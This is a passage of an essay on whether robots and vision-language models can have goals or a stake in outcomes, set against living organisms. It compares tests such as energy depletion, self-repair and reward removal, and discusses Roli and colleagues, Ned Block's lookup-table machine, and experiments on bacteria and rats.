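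| The reward stops | A system with its own stake goes on seeking what sustains it.† | The affordances stay the same.† | A robot that has finished learning keeps its goal. One that is still learning gradually loses it.† |

People can adjust their judgments of what they can do when their bodies change. In 1987, the psychologist Leonard Mark had people wear 10 cm blocks under their feet and judge the highest seat they could sit on. They were inaccurate at first but improved during the session, without practising on the seats. A robot could make a similar adjustment by measuring its own width or learning from a few collisions. All three views are compatible with that result and differ only on whether the robot has gained anything. The test is more useful for distinguishing a person or robot from the vision-language model on its own, which has no body that could change.

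The test of running down a system's energy separates the views less clearly than it appears to in the table. A robot with a rule about its battery will drive to the dock when its charge is low, but it may keep going while its motor overheats if nobody wrote a rule for that. An animal that gets too hot looks for shade, but animals can't regulate everything either. The sleeper in the room with carbon monoxide, for example, does nothing to save herself. The test therefore measures how many threats a system can handle, and a well-equipped robot might handle more than a simple animal.

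The most direct test of the self-maintenance view is to break a part of a system and check whether the system repairs it, not just whether it keeps performing. A robot that finds a new way to walk on a damaged leg hasn't repaired the leg, and the simulated robot that recovered after its light sensors were swapped hadn't repaired anything either. But animals don't usually regrow a lost leg, so the test has to cover more than one part.

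Removing the reward changes a robot's behaviour only if the robot is still learning, because only then do its estimates fall. In the earlier example, moving onto the charger was worth 1, climbing the ramp was worth 0.9, and each adjustment covered half the difference. With the reward at zero, the value of the final move falls to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 over three runs. The value of the climb falls more slowly, to 0.45 after the third run. Eventually the robot no longer prefers the ramp to driving in circles, even though charging would still keep it running.

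Living things don't reliably pass this test either. That is a problem for a defender of the self-maintenance view, who could say that the result shows the goal is borrowed, since a system that really needed the charge would keep looking for it. In 1969, the biochemist Julius Adler showed that mutant *E. coli* that can't digest the sugar galactose still swim towards it. Like a robot whose learning has been turned off, they don't change their behaviour even though the sugar no longer feeds them.

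In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats a short period each day in which they could press one lever for food or another for electrical stimulation of the brain. Some rats chose the stimulation so consistently that they were starving, even though food was still good for them.

A defender can answer both experiments by saying that what is good for an organism depends on what keeps it going, regardless of what it pursues. This answer is consistent, but it means neither persistence nor its absence can show whether a system has a stake.

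### If the imitation were perfect

Roli and colleagues consider the objection to their own argument that there might be no observation that could distinguish an organism from a sophisticated algorithm imitating one, in which case the difference might have no practical importance. They agree that people are easily fooled. Their example, from Douglas Hofstadter, is a dot of red light in a San Francisco museum that seemed to dodge whenever a visitor tried to touch it. Simple feedback controlled the dot, but it was tempting to think it was escaping on purpose.

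The objection is less of a problem for someone who thinks fit is enough for meaningful perception. On this view, if a robot detects every gap it can get through and steers through it, there is nothing further for it to imitate. On the history-based view, an investigator would need the training records to tell the trained robot from its chance duplicate. On the self-maintenance view, she would need to examine the robot's internal workings.

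Roli and colleagues hold that no algorithm can do everything an organism does, so they could have replied more simply that a perfect imitation should be impossible. But no test of finite length could establish this. Suppose a test has 20 rounds, with ten possible situations in each. A program could in principle store a suitable response to every sequence of situations, though it would need 10²⁰ entries for the last round alone. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine of this type in 1981 to argue that intelligence is more than a capacity for intelligent behaviour.

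Nobody could build a lookup table that covered everything an animal might meet, so when a machine copes with long and varied tests, we can be fairly confident that it has a more compact way of detecting and learning what works. Its behaviour is therefore good evidence that it detects affordances. The same behaviour is much weaker evidence that the outcome matters to the machine, because a mechanism for detecting and learning can work whether or not it does.

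Their reply begins with how organisms are organised. The theory that attributes agency to organisms also explains how they maintain and repair themselves, so it doesn't depend on an impression that they are acting on purpose. This is a good reply, because we could tell a cell from a robot by disabling a part of each and waiting to see which one replaced it, even if the two had behaved identically until then.

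Roli and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested these basic abilities in a laboratory. Taken literally, that is too modest, since biologists have long watched cells repair themselves. Researchers still need to test whether closure of constraints explains how cells do this and distinguishes everything that acts for itself from what doesn't. Even if the test succeeded, the sceptic could still reply that a cell can keep itself going without anything going well *for* it.

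They also argue that their account explains more than an account that treats agency as evolved processing of inputs and outputs. They say they couldn't have asked the questions in their article without it. That last point is weak support for the account, because a false theory such as astrology also lets people ask questions they couldn't ask without it.

The claim about explanation is better, at least for cells. Closure helps explain why a starving bacterium eventually stops swimming, since it can no longer renew the parts it swims with. A description of how its receptors affect its tumbling leaves that out. But the trained robot has no closure, so closure can't explain why it takes the ramp instead of the longer route. Its history of rewards explains that quite well. So even if closure provides the best available account of bacteria, that doesn't show that only living things have goals.
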